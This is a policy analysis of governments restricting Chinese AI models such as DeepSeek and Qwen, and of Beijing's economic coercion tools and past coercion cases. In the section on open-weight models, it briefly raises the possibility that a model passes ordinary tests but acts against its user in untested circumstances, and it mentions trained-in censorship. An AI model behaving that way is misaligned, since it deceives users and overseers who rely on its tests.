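# Chinese Economic Coercion and Allied Restrictions on Foreign AI Models

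## Chinese AI models and the ways a government can restrict them

Since early 2025, several governments have restricted Chinese AI models, most of them citing data security. Many also depend on China as a customer or supplier, so they have to consider whether Beijing will respond with economic coercion, the use or threat of trade or investment measures to make another government change a policy.

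On 6 February 2025, South Korea blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up's chatbot, on government devices. Fortune (2025) reported that officials were uneasy about how the company collected user data. Within a month, South Korea had also halted new downloads of the app, and China's foreign ministry had urged it not to "politicize" trade issues, according to GZERO Media's *South Korea halts downloads of DeepSeek*. The warning was mild, but China is one of the largest buyers of South Korean goods, so a ministry in Seoul that wants a Chinese model off its computers has to consider how the ban might hurt the country's exporters.

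Most governments that face this choice are middle powers. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what that term means, but for AI, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some leverage over how people use models built elsewhere. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold in a 2025 Californian law. France and Canada are boundary cases because Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but outside estimates indicate that neither had reached that threshold by 30 July 2026. The definition depends on a jurisdiction's place in the AI economy rather than its wealth, so it includes the European Union as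 well as Kenya and Nigeria.

A middle power cannot regulate how a Chinese company builds an AI model, so it can only act when the model reaches its own country. A PRC-origin AI system is an AI model whose developer is based in the People's Republic of China, or a product built on such a model. These systems arrive in four forms, and the form determines both the risks and what a government can block.

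### How a Chinese model reaches its users

The most familiar form is the consumer app, which sends a user's question to the developer's computers and returns an answer. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores personal data, including users' requests and uploaded files, on computers in China (Insurance Journal, *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek*, 2026). The fear is that Chinese agencies will read those requests and files. Harrell's *Managing the Risks of China's Access to U.S. Data* (2025) sets out the legal basis for that fear: a 2017 law obliges Chinese companies and citizens to assist intelligence work, and regulations from 2021 require companies to report software flaws to a ministry within 48 hours, almost certainly before customers have a patch.

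There is less evidence of actual abuse. Harrell reviewed the Center for Strategic and International Studies' public list of major cyber incidents since 2006 and found no case in which Beijing clearly relied on a large international Chinese technology firm to carry out a hack. Some such cases may never have become public, and Harrell suspects that Beijing would hold back until a firm's products were too deeply embedded in foreign networks to remove easily. A government that wants to act anyway can delete the app from official phones, press Apple and Google to delist it, or order internet providers to block its address. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network, which disguises their location.

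An app is one kind of hosted service, in which the model runs on the provider's servers. Businesses more often reach those servers through a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests automatically. This also sends data out of the country, in larger amounts. The provider controls updates too, so it can change the model's behaviour overnight or switch it off. Harrell illustrates the harm one bad update can do with an American example. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that caused perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion of damage. Governments can restrict hosted services reasonably well, because there is usually a contract to forbid and a network address to block. But the host need not be Chinese, since any cloud company can run a freely available Chinese model on its own machines and sell access to it. The data then go to that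 company and may never reach China, so a rule against sending data to China would not cover the service, though a rule against PRC-origin systems would.

The third form, the open-weight model, makes that arrangement possible. Its developer publishes the weights, the learned parameters that determine how the model processes information, for anyone to download and run. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a US congressional commission on China, distinguishes this from a fully open-source model, which also comes with its code and training data. Running the weights on one's own machine avoids two of the alleged risks, because the user doesn't have to send anything abroad and the file stays the same until they replace it.

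A downloaded model still carries whatever its developer trained into it. Political censorship is the better documented risk. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to "adhere to core socialist values", and in practice developers keep politically sensitive material out of the training data, as Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*. A more alarming possibility is that a model could pass ordinary tests but act against its user in circumstances the tests did not cover. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption spreads Chinese ideology and security flaws into foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". A government can give orders about downloaded models to its own staff and to firms it already supervises, but it has very little control over private downloads.

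The last form is another firm's product that contains a Chinese model. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of this practice in the United States. Airbnb, one of their examples, runs customised versions of Qwen, the open-weight model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One of them is an assistant for guests and hosts, and few of the guests can know that it uses a Chinese model. It handles roughly 80,000 exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

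Products built on Chinese models can inherit their censorship. Wang cites the China Media Project, a research group, which found that a local-language chatbot in Uganda adapted from Qwen repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's own government. Governments can exclude such products in their purchasing contracts or require sellers to disclose which model they use. Both measures depend on the seller knowing which model is in the product and reporting it truthfully.

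### The ladder of restrictions

Governments can choose among five restrictions, which run from narrow to broad according to how many people and firms they bind.

1. A ban on official devices stops public servants from using the system on government phones and computers. Australia imposed one on DeepSeek in February 2025.
2. Exclusion from procurement stops public bodies from buying the system, or products that contain it. The US Department of Homeland Security issued such an order in July 2026 and made it public in October. It told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek, along with any third-party product developed using it, and barred them from buying more, the Associated Press reported in *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).
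3. Exclusion from critical infrastructure extends the rule to private operators of power grids, hospitals, banks and the like. Taiwan has gone part of the way: its digital ministry urged such companies to follow the ban it had placed on government agencies, according to Jitterbit's *China's DeepSeek ban begins in US*.
4. A data-protection order binds a service across the whole country because of how it handles personal data. Italy's authorities asked DeepSeek in January 2025 what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept them in China. The app disappeared from the Apple and Google stores there, as Tech.co's *Which Countries Have Banned DeepSeek Already?* recounts, and Italy banned it nationwide.
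5. A market-wide ban forbids everyone to use PRC-origin systems, in any form. None of the governments above has gone this far. Senator Josh Hawley proposed such a law in the United States in 2025, and Cooper, in *The US Wants to Restrict Corporate Use of Chinese AI* (2026), relayed a CNBC report that Washington wanted to limit companies' use as well.

A restriction on a higher rung does not always cover more of the four forms. Italy's order covered the entire population but targeted an app that sends personal data to China. A company in Milan that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server sends no data there. The American order binds only civilian agencies, but on paper it covers every product they use that contains the model. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that agencies will struggle to trace those products in practice.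 Private use remains legal.

A ban on official devices takes almost no revenue from a Chinese company. Beijing has more reason to take offence when a government bans the product from the whole market, because that government is telling every customer in the country that the product is unsafe because of where it comes from.

### How far Chinese models have spread

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) provides the best count of open-weight models, tracking about 1,500 of them on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models had 723 million, and European models had 163 million. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. The shift is even greater among developers who adapt existing models for their own purposes, with 70%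 of new adaptations in February 2026 based on Chinese models.

Download counts are a crude measure. Automated systems repeatedly download the same small model, which inflates the total, while a company that serves millions of customers from one download adds only one to the count. Lambert and Brand also sort models by where the developer is headquartered, so their figures don't show which countries the users are in. However, they find that the other data they could get support the same conclusion.

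Some of those data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. It measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In the week to 22 November 2026 it handled 210 trillion tokens, and six Chinese models among the top nine accounted for 111 trillion, a little over half, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Open-weight models from all countries took 78% of tokens the following week, but closed models, which customers can only rent, received nearly three-quarters of the money, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). OpenRouter's customers choose among dozens of models by price and quality, so they probably favour cheaper models more than a bank or a ministry would.

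There are only rough estimates of global AI use, because nobody measures all of it and any figure has to rest on a sample. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, estimates that the Chinese share of global AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% at the end of 2025. Use in research is easier to observe because scientists name their tools. Among papers that used a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5% of all open-weight use, according to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

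Customs officers cannot stop model weights from spreading. A copy of the weights works whether or not the developer approves, and anyone can rename it, adapt it and pass it on. The chairmen of the two House committees stress that each product built this way carries the original model's training without disclosing its origin, and that tracing such products is far harder than locating a piece of telecoms equipment. A ban can keep a law-abiding bank from installing the next version, but it cannot recall the files that people already have.

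Because companies can download these models without paying the developer, a ban costs the developer little revenue. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb and DoorDash, the delivery company, had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. If a middle power ordered its own firms to stop using Qwen in this way, Alibaba would lose influence and perhaps future customers, but hardly any present income. A ban on Chinese cars or telecoms equipment, by contrast, costs the maker sales from the first day. On commercial grounds alone, Beijing therefore has less reason to retaliate when a country restricts downloadable models.

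The open release of Chinese models may have political rather than commercial grounds. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House Homeland Security Committee's investigators quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe cheap technology exports as a way to bind users. Commercial terms are also changing, and some new licences require large business users to negotiate a separate agreement. Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* that China published draft rules in October 2026 that could restrict exports of models with 2 trillion parameters or more, a size that the newest flagship models from Alibaba and Moonshot exceed. If the rules take effect, Beijing may itself limit foreign access to the largest models, and a middle power's ban would then matter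 mainly for smaller and older ones.

### The case against restricting

The most obvious objection to restricting Chinese models is cost. Judging by OpenRouter's shares of tokens and spending, a token from a closed model costs roughly ten times as much as one from an open-weight model. Part of the difference pays for better quality, and not every open-weight model is Chinese. But AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, use so many tokens that the price difference determines which projects are worth doing. The House committees, which are hostile to Chinese models, concede that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Lambert and Brand's findings are a little more encouraging. Chinese open models had a smaller lead over American ones in performance than in downloads, and two large American releases, from OpenAI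 and Nvidia, had spread unusually fast for their size. A firm that had to switch would have alternatives, but they would cost more.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argued in 2025 that competition from Chinese models benefits American AI. It credited pressure from DeepSeek for Google's release of a far more efficient model, and noted that DeepSeek had published a training technique American engineers could learn from. The first claim rests on little more than timing. The argument also assumes a country has its own frontier developers to spur on. A middle power has none, but if it excluded Chinese suppliers it would lose bargaining power as a buyer and depend more heavily on American suppliers, whose newest models Washington can also withhold. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, and a former American official quoted in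 Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result.

Openness also has security value. Researchers who may not run Chinese models cannot study how attackers will use them. Cato also expected different models to find different flaws in the same software, so a country that bans some models leaves some flaws undiscovered. A ban also does not stop attackers from using the models. According to public reports, which the House committees cite as a warning about Chinese AI, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026 with a Chinese-made hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korea had blocked DeepSeek on government devices twenty months earlier. The break-ins are good evidence that freely available models can be dangerous,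 but they give little support to restrictions on who may use the models at work, because such restrictions would not have stopped the attacker.

Few opponents object to the narrowest restrictions, which cover only government data and devices. Cato itself accepted that highly sensitive government data should be kept away from Chinese AI, and it endorsed a bill to keep DeepSeek off federal devices. Such limits have little effect on innovation. The real disagreement is over rules for private firms. Advocates of restriction argue that delay is expensive, and the objections above do not answer this. A House committee warned about the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small carriers kept buying their equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it.

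The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt. The committees estimate that replacing a model inside a product can take months, but no equipment has to be removed from masts. Carriers knew where their equipment was, however, while many firms could not say which of their suppliers' products contain a Chinese model. A government worried about a similar dependence could therefore start by requiring firms to record every model they use, including those in suppliers' products, regardless of the country it comes from. Chinese developers would lose no sales under this requirement, and Beijing would have little to retaliate against.

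## How economic coercion works, from trigger to concession

Economic coercion usually runs through five steps. A country's government adopts a policy that Beijing objects to, Chinese officials issue a warning, China acts against the country's trade or companies, the country's firms lose money, and the government decides whether to keep the policy. The sequence can stop early, and Beijing's response to South Korea's restrictions on DeepSeek appears to have stopped at the warning.

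Warnings are typically vague. In October 2026 the press reported that the EU might extend its understanding with China on hybrid cars to chemicals and other sectors. China's commerce ministry replied that it would take "all necessary measures" if the EU insisted on discriminatory restrictions, according to Xinhua's *China to take all necessary measures should EU impose discriminatory trade restrictions* (2026). The ministry did not say which European products it might hit, or when. Beijing can quietly drop a warning this vague, and in the meantime European exporters don't know whether their goods are at risk.

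If the government backs down at this point, outsiders may never find out. The economists Clayton, Coppola and colleagues point out that many threats are never carried out because the target complies, which leaves little evidence. The public record therefore probably overrepresents cases in which the warning failed, and may make Chinese pressure look less effective than it is.

When a warning fails, China can close its market to the target country's exports or withhold supplies that the country needs. *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) explains why these threats work under different conditions. Refusing to buy hurts when the exporter has few other buyers and must cut its price steeply to sell to them. Western sanctions on Russian oil and gas did less damage than intended because China and India bought so much of both. Refusing to sell hurts when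 the buyer has no good substitute. For example, China cannot easily copy the Dutch company ASML's machines for making advanced chips, or buy such machines elsewhere.

Either threat can be formal or informal. A formal measure is a published order that cites a law. An informal one might be slow customs inspections, a sudden problem with an exporter's paperwork or a boycott encouraged by state media. Officials can deny that an informal measure exists and end it without publicly backing down, but the target may be unsure what it has to do to get the measure lifted. Export licensing has features of both, because the rule is public but officials decide each application in private.

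The target gives in only if doing so leaves it better off than refusing, a condition that Clayton and his co-authors call the participation constraint. China can loosen that constraint by making refusal more painful or by offering a reward for compliance. The target can tighten it by finding other buyers and suppliers.

### Pressure on firms and pressure on governments

China can threaten a government or pressure companies directly. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this choice in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, using an American example. Suppose Washington threatens to withhold American goods to make a small European country stop using Huawei equipment. The equipment becomes more useful as more firms adopt it.

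If Washington threatens firms one at a time, each firm considers only its own cost of dropping Huawei. But each firm that drops Huawei makes the equipment less attractive to the firms still using it, so they become easier to push. A government would take this effect into account and resist more. Washington may still prefer to threaten the government, because the firms it can hurt most may not be the ones using Huawei. If it has great leverage over carmakers but little over the telecoms companies that use Huawei, it can threaten the carmakers' supplies unless the government makes the telecoms companies drop Huawei. The model predicts pressure on governments when the great power cares a great deal about the technology and has most of its leverage over another industry.

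A dispute over Chinese AI would probably fit that description. A fruit exporter that loses its Chinese customers cannot lift a ban on Qwen, but it will urge its government to do so. Pressuring individual firms makes more sense when the decision is theirs, such as when a manufacturer with large sales in China considers voluntarily dropping a Chinese AI model. This model of coercion is simplified because it assumes that a government can direct its own companies at will and that it stays passive while a foreign power threatens them. In practice, a government that expects such threats can prepare for them.

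### China's legal toolkit in late 2026

China has built most of its formal instruments since 2020. In a report for the Dutch government's China Knowledge Network, Qiao-Franco, Creemers and colleagues describe how China turned export controls from a tool against weapons proliferation into a broader means of economic pressure. They identify the Export Control Law of 2020 as the main step.

The law covers dual-use items, which are goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The commerce ministry can require a licence for an item or forbid its sale to a named company. In June 2026 it put ten American and 20 Japanese entities on its export control list, according to CMS's *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit*. Chinese exporters may not sell them dual-use items, and nobody in a third country may pass Chinese-origin dual-use items on to them.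 Another 20 Japanese entities went on a watch list. Their suppliers need a separate licence for each deal, a risk assessment and a written promise that the goods will not strengthen Japan's military. The ministry has no deadline for deciding, so a delay can do much the same damage as a refusal.

Licensing also gives Beijing a threat that it can pause and renew. Since April 2025 exporters have needed case-by-case licences for seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that this requirement remains in force. China announced much wider controls in October 2025, then suspended them for a year after talks with Washington. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls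 until January 10* (2026). It also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States for two more months, although the ban on sales to American military users stayed in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Short extensions suit Beijing while it is still negotiating, because the other side has to keep giving it reasons to renew them.

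China uses its unreliable entity list, also from 2020, to punish named foreign companies. It barred the 11 American entities it listed in April 2025 from trading with China or making new investments there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that Beijing has suspended these measures too. In October 2025 the commerce ministry, MOFCOM, listed TechInsights, which takes chips apart to analyse them, and several others. It accused the group of military-technical cooperation with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China" and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese enterprises. MOFCOM might make the last accusation against a testing firm whose findings led a government to exclude a Chinese model.

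The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 lets the state put people and organisations responsible for foreign sanctions on a countermeasure list. Companies in China, including subsidiaries of foreign groups, must carry out the countermeasures. In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, added two regulations that go further.

Order 834, on supply chains, matters most for a government restricting AI. Its Article 14 applies where a foreign state breaches international law by adopting "discriminatory prohibitions, restrictions, or other similar measures" (translation from Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*). China may respond by restricting trade in goods, technology and services, or charging special fees. Article 15 covers foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese partners or discriminate against them. In June the commerce ministry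 issued procedures for investigations, which Chinese companies can request. Investigators must consider flows of data and information as well as goods, according to Akin's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026), and Akin expects future cases to cover "digital decoupling". A ban on PRC-origin AI systems could plausibly fall under Article 14. A bank that dropped its Chinese model supplier could fall under Article 15, although the supplier would have to show substantial harm, or the threat of it, to China's supply chains.

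Order 835 deals with foreign laws that reach into China. It lets the justice ministry declare a foreign measure unlawful and forbid anyone to carry it out. The order also creates a "Malicious Entity List". Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) observes that the list covers those who "promote" such measures, which suggests that lobbying for one could be enough to be listed. In August 2026 the ministry barred compliance with parts of an EU subsidy investigation into the online retailer JD.com, according to China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026).

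The law firm cautioned in April that China had used the unreliable entity list and the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law relatively rarely, so the practical risk was hard to judge. But export-control listings have become frequent. China imposed them on 64 American, Japanese and European entities between 22 June and 24 July 2026.

### Beijing's account

Chinese officials reject the word coercion and describe these instruments as lawful answers to discrimination by others. The timing often supports this account. On 23 July 2026 the EU put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on its Russia sanctions list. The next day China listed 14 EU entities, and MOFCOM named the EU's decision as the reason. The ministry also said that China's June listing of ten American entities, and its government procurement measures against 46 American companies, responded to Washington's list of "Chinese military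 companies" (both explanations come from one press conference; MOFCOM 2026). Analysts quoted in China Daily's *Industrial, supply chain rule enacted* (2026) call Order 834 a measured reply to disruption caused by other economies and say it is not about decoupling. The United States used extraterritorial export controls long before China did.

The account fits some cases better than others. When China restricted exports to 20 Japanese entities in February 2026, MOFCOM objected to their part in strengthening Japan's military, which is hard to describe as trade discrimination. Punishing a company for its statements about China is even harder to describe that way. Qiao-Franco and Creemers accept that China developed its controls in response to American ones, but conclude that the main purpose of China's controls is to enable "deterrence and coercion in economic warfare".

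China also restricts foreign software. In August 2026 it opened its first national security investigation under its Foreign Trade Law, into imported printers and copiers with software that foreigners developed, tested or maintained, according to Global Times' *China launches first national security investigation in foreign trade* (2026). CTILS's *Experts say China's first national security investigation in foreign trade marks governance* reports that Chinese experts defended the investigation as proportionate, saying it covers only products closely connected to national security. A government that keeps DeepSeek off official devices could use nearly the same defence.

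Whether a measure is called coercion or a countermeasure makes little difference to the costs the targeted government has to weigh. A lawful countermeasure can cost the country's exporters as much as an unlawful one, and the same measure can both respond to a foreign policy and be meant to reverse it.

### Why integration creates power

China can inflict these losses because of trade that benefited both sides. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024) show that large-scale production makes a dominant supplier cheaper and better, which draws customers away from its rivals, so the rivals lose scale and become worse alternatives. Every buyer gains from the dominant supplier as long as trade continues, but a buyer that loses access has only poor alternatives left.

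In the economists' model, a buyer's inside option is its position if it complies with the great power's demands, and its outside option is its position if it refuses. The gap between them is the great power's leverage. The great power demands concessions worth exactly that gap, so the buyer ends up no better off than if it had refused. A usable substitute therefore protects the buyer by improving its outside option, whereas the great power can take back the gains from a better deal by demanding more concessions.

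They also give a formula for the damage. Leaving out a term for returns to scale, the proportional loss to a firm cut off from one country's goods is roughly

loss ≈ Ω × ω ÷ (σ − 1)

Here Ω is the share of the firm's spending that goes to this type of good, ω is the share of that good it buys from the country in question, and σ measures how easily it can switch to versions from other countries. Suppose a firm spends 10% of its budget on electronic components and buys 20% of them from China. If σ is 3, it loses about 1% of its value. If σ is 6, because other suppliers make nearly the same parts, it loses about 0.4%.

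The approximation works for small shares, but the loss rises much faster when a supplier is close to a monopoly. Clayton, Coppola and colleagues calculate that cutting a supplier's share from 95% to 85% can remove as much of its power as cutting it from 85% to 50%. A country dependent on Chinese magnets could become much more secure by adding one modest alternative source, without replacing China altogether.

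By these measures, nearly all of China's power comes from trade in goods, whereas about three-quarters of America's comes from finance. If Beijing retaliated over AI, it would probably restrict exports of magnets, batteries or components rather than access to AI models, and it cannot take back open-weight models it has already released. But the estimates count only the loss of Chinese supplies. A country that sells a lot to China and buys few essential inputs from it would look safe by this measure, yet could suffer badly if China stopped buying.

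Substitutes also weaken the shared system. As each country builds its own, the system loses scale and becomes less attractive, which gives the remaining users more reason to leave. The 2024 paper calls this a "fragmentation doom loop". In its example of payment systems, every country ends up banning the dominant foreign service, and all are worse off than if there were no great power to fear. The paper acknowledges that this result depends on stark assumptions, but it is still a reason not to try to make everything at home.

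### A decision rule, for illustration

In the model, a great power never has to carry out its threat because it knows exactly how much the target will accept. Real governments have to guess, and the illustrative rule below sets out what they must estimate. All its numbers are invented.

A government restricts Chinese AI when

V > p × L × (1 − d) − C

and China applies pressure when

q × B > K + R

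| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value of the restriction to the country | $100 million |
| p | Chance that China applies pressure | 0.25 |
| L | Gross loss if it does | $1,000 million |
| d | Share of the loss recovered by trade diversion | 0.4 |
| C | Expected compensation from partners | 0 |
| q | Chance that the target yields | 0.2 |
| B | Benefit to China if the target yields | $300 million |
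| K | China's own cost of applying pressure | $50 million |
| R | Expected cost to China of joint retaliation | 0 |

Trade diversion means selling the blocked goods to other buyers, or buying the missing ones from other suppliers. It reduces the loss from $1 billion to $600 million. With a one-in-four chance of pressure, the expected loss is $150 million, which exceeds the $100 million the restriction is worth, so the government does not impose the restriction.

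Several things could change the government's decision. If partners promised to pay it $240 million in the event of pressure, that promise would have an expected value of $60 million and would reduce the expected loss to $90 million. Better diversion would also be enough, since at d = 0.7 the expected loss is $75 million without any help from partners. The government could also restrict less. Suppose a ban on official devices alone is worth $70 million and carries only a 5% chance of pressure because it costs Chinese developers little. The expected loss is then $30 million, less than half of what the ban is worth.

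If China applies pressure, its one-in-five chance (q = 0.2) of winning $300 million is worth $60 million. This exceeds the $50 million cost, so China goes ahead. It would not do so if it expected joint retaliation to cost it another $20 million, or if q fell to 0.15. The two halves of the rule are connected because a target with good alternatives and generous partners can hold out longer, which lowers q and in turn p. Compensation may therefore deter the pressure whose damage it is meant to cover.

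The rule leaves out reputation, which makes a large difference in the example. Once pressure has begun, p rises from 0.25 to 1. Even with its partners' $240 million, the government now loses $360 million to keep a restriction worth $100 million. If it cared only about this dispute, it would give in, and q would be close to 1 rather than 0.2. Governments that hold out presumably fear that a concession would invite more demands.

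Beijing may benefit from pressure even when the target never yields, if punishing one country discourages others from passing similar restrictions. If Beijing values that effect at $40 million, its expected gain rises from $60 million to $100 million, and $20 million of retaliation no longer deters it.

Domestic politics can lead either government to depart from the sum. Exporters who lose their Chinese customers know they have been hurt and will lobby hard, while the benefits of a safer AI supply are spread across the whole population and are hard to price. But voters may rally behind a government that a foreign power is openly threatening, and make it harder for that government to back down. In China, the officials who order a measure do not personally bear its cost, which falls on Chinese importers and exporters, so they may act even where K is high.

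## What past coercion cases cost and achieved

A government that fears Chinese pressure over an AI restriction can look at what happened to countries that angered Beijing over other issues. Researchers have collected hundreds of such cases, but they disagree about which disputes to include, and even more about when coercion has succeeded.

### How researchers count cases

Victor Cha, Ellen Kim and Andy Lim assembled the largest collection of cases for their book *China's Weaponization of Trade* (2026). At the book's launch, released as the podcast episode *How should we combat China's economic coercion?* (State of Play, 2026), Cha counted more than 600 cases since 1997, affecting 18 countries and 470 companies. The collection includes disputes in which China used "non-market mechanisms" in trade to influence another state's sovereign choices. The targets include companies and individuals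 as well as states, according to Georgetown University's *China's Weaponization of Trade* (2026), and the earliest entries concern Hollywood films about Tibet, so China has tried to change a government's policy far fewer than 600 times.

Cha nevertheless considers the total too low because many governments and firms hide the damage for fear of retaliation, as Financial News' *Victor Cha Says 'Security with the U.S., Economy with China Is Over'* (2026) reported from a lecture in Seoul. Totals also depend on how thoroughly researchers search. In his earlier testimony to Congress, *Examining China's Coercive Economic Tactics*, Cha counted the same 18 countries but only about 123 companies, starting from 2008. According to Axios' *Economic coercion is China's favorite new foreign policy tool* (2023), the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found 19 target countries between 2020 and 2022 alone,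 whereas Cha's team found 18 in almost three decades.

*Global weaponised trade and economic coercion case studies database* (Toohey and Wagner, 2025) covers cases worldwide from 2008 to 2024 and includes any case in which a stakeholder alleges coercion. Toohey and Wagner do not judge whether the measures were lawful or legitimate. The database is useful for finding disputes, but it can't show how common coercion is, because angry exporters can allege coercion over routine customs disputes and others may be too frightened to complain.

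OECD's *Trade Impacts of Economic Coercion* (2024) examines four cases closely, three of them Chinese and one Russian. Its economists looked for sudden, large drops in trade in one country's goods while similar trade with other countries continued. They compare this method to looking for "red flags" of corruption, and they decline to say whether any of the four cases was coercion. They measured the effects on trade but not on national income, investment or tourism, and they did not test whether the pressure worked.

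Wu and Lo's *The Threat of China's Economic Coercion* assesses effectiveness by asking whether the target changed its policy or responded in some other way. It then compares the affected sector's trade with China, the sector's trade with other countries, and the target country's total trade with China. Cha uses a wider test that also counts a target's later restraint on other issues. China has often succeeded by this wider test, though it has mostly failed by the narrower one.

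### Five cases compared

| Target | Trigger | Chinese measures | Loss | Trade diversion | Political outcome | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2010 | Nobel Peace Prize for the dissident Liu Xiaobo | Unannounced block on salmon | Direct salmon sales to China | Other salmon markets stayed open | Substantial concessions to restore relations | About six years |
| South Korea, 2016 | Agreement to host an American missile defence system | Closure of Lotte's shops, curbs on tourism and pop music | Lotte sold its shops for a fraction of its investment | Little, since shops and tourism are hard to redirect | Kept the system but promised limits on future ones | Eased from late 2017 |
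| Australia, 2020 | Call for an inquiry into the origins of COVID-19 | Duties, informal bans and technical barriers on about ten products | Measures covered 6% of goods exports | Good for coal, poor for wine and lobster | Kept its policies, with some concessions in later talks | About four years |
| Lithuania, 2021 | "Taiwanese" representative office in Vilnius | Customs rejections, pressure on multinationals | Exports to China fell by over 90%, then stayed about 75% down | New markets, with American help | Opened the office anyway | Exports still depressed through 2022 |
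| Japan, 2025 | Prime minister's remarks about Taiwan | Travel warnings, seafood ban, export controls | Imports of dysprosium ore fell 82% in early 2026 | Slow, because few others supply it | No retraction | Still under way in mid-2026 |

The losses are in different units because few sources measured the same thing. Cha testified that the damage since 2008 totals tens of billions of dollars. That is small relative to the combined output of the 18 affected countries over more than a decade, but it fell on a limited number of companies.

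**Norway.** Beijing punished the Norwegian government over a Nobel Peace Prize that an independent committee had awarded and nobody in Oslo could take back. Norway could only offer better behaviour in future. It received little support from the United States or the rest of Europe, and it made substantial concessions when the two countries restored relations in December 2016, according to *Protecting U.S. Allies and Partners from Chinese Economic Coercion*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Norwegian leaders also declined to meet the Dalai Lama when he visited. Salmon is a minor part of an economy that depends largely on oil and gas, so lost sales alone don't explain why Norway gave way. The OECD notes that a coercing state may also close its normal diplomatic channels, and six years without them may have worried Oslo more than the lost salmon sales.

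**South Korea.** The THAAD missile defence system was meant to protect South Korea from North Korean missiles, but Beijing saw it as a threat to China. The retail group Lotte had provided land for it, and China closed most of the company's Chinese shops until it sold up. *Tough trade*, Hackenbroich's study for the European Council on Foreign Relations, describes how China also imposed what amounted to a ban on tourism to South Korea. Korean pop groups lost concerts, and Chinese streaming services dropped their music.

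Seoul kept THAAD but accepted the "three noes", which according to Cha included promises not to install more such systems and not to join a three-way missile defence with the United States and Japan. It is hard to say how much of this came from the trade pressure. Moon Jae-in, who had been sceptical of THAAD from the start, became president in May 2017. Another influence, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, was President Trump's demand that South Korea pay for the system, which gave Seoul reason to doubt that Washington would support it in a long dispute.

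**Australia.** The measures covered about 15% of Australia's goods exports to China, or 6% of its goods exports to the world. Goods exports make up roughly a fifth of the Australian economy, so trade worth a little over 1% of GDP was at risk. Sales to China of most affected products fell to zero or nearly zero within a month. But Australia did not lose all that income, because India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan bought much more from it. World energy prices also happened to be high during the dispute, which helped coal exporters.

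Beijing sent Canberra a list of demands that included curbs on the Australian press. Australia did not meet them, and the pressure is usually judged to have failed. In *Economic Coercion and Grey Zone Competition*, McDonagh and Bachmann (2025) accept that the total costs were smaller than expected and that Australia kept the policies China objected to. But they argue that the measures destabilised Australian federal politics, which contributed to concessions favourable to Beijing in the talks to restore trade. This is a useful correction, but both sides usually make concessions in a negotiation, and China gave up its import duties. China seems to have gained something, though far less than it had demanded.

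**Lithuania.** Taiwan usually names its foreign offices after Taipei, but Lithuania allowed one with "Taiwanese" in the name. Within weeks Chinese customs were rejecting Lithuanian goods or failing to process them, sometimes citing computer problems. Cha reports a 91% drop in exports to China, while the Council on Foreign Relations reports an 80% decline in 2021. According to the OECD's monthly figures, exports fell to 10% of their 2019 average in December 2021 and to 0.17% in January 2022, then recovered to about a quarter of the 2019 level for the rest of 2022. Cha's figure is close to the December drop, but 80% can't be right for 2021 as a whole, because the collapse began only in December.

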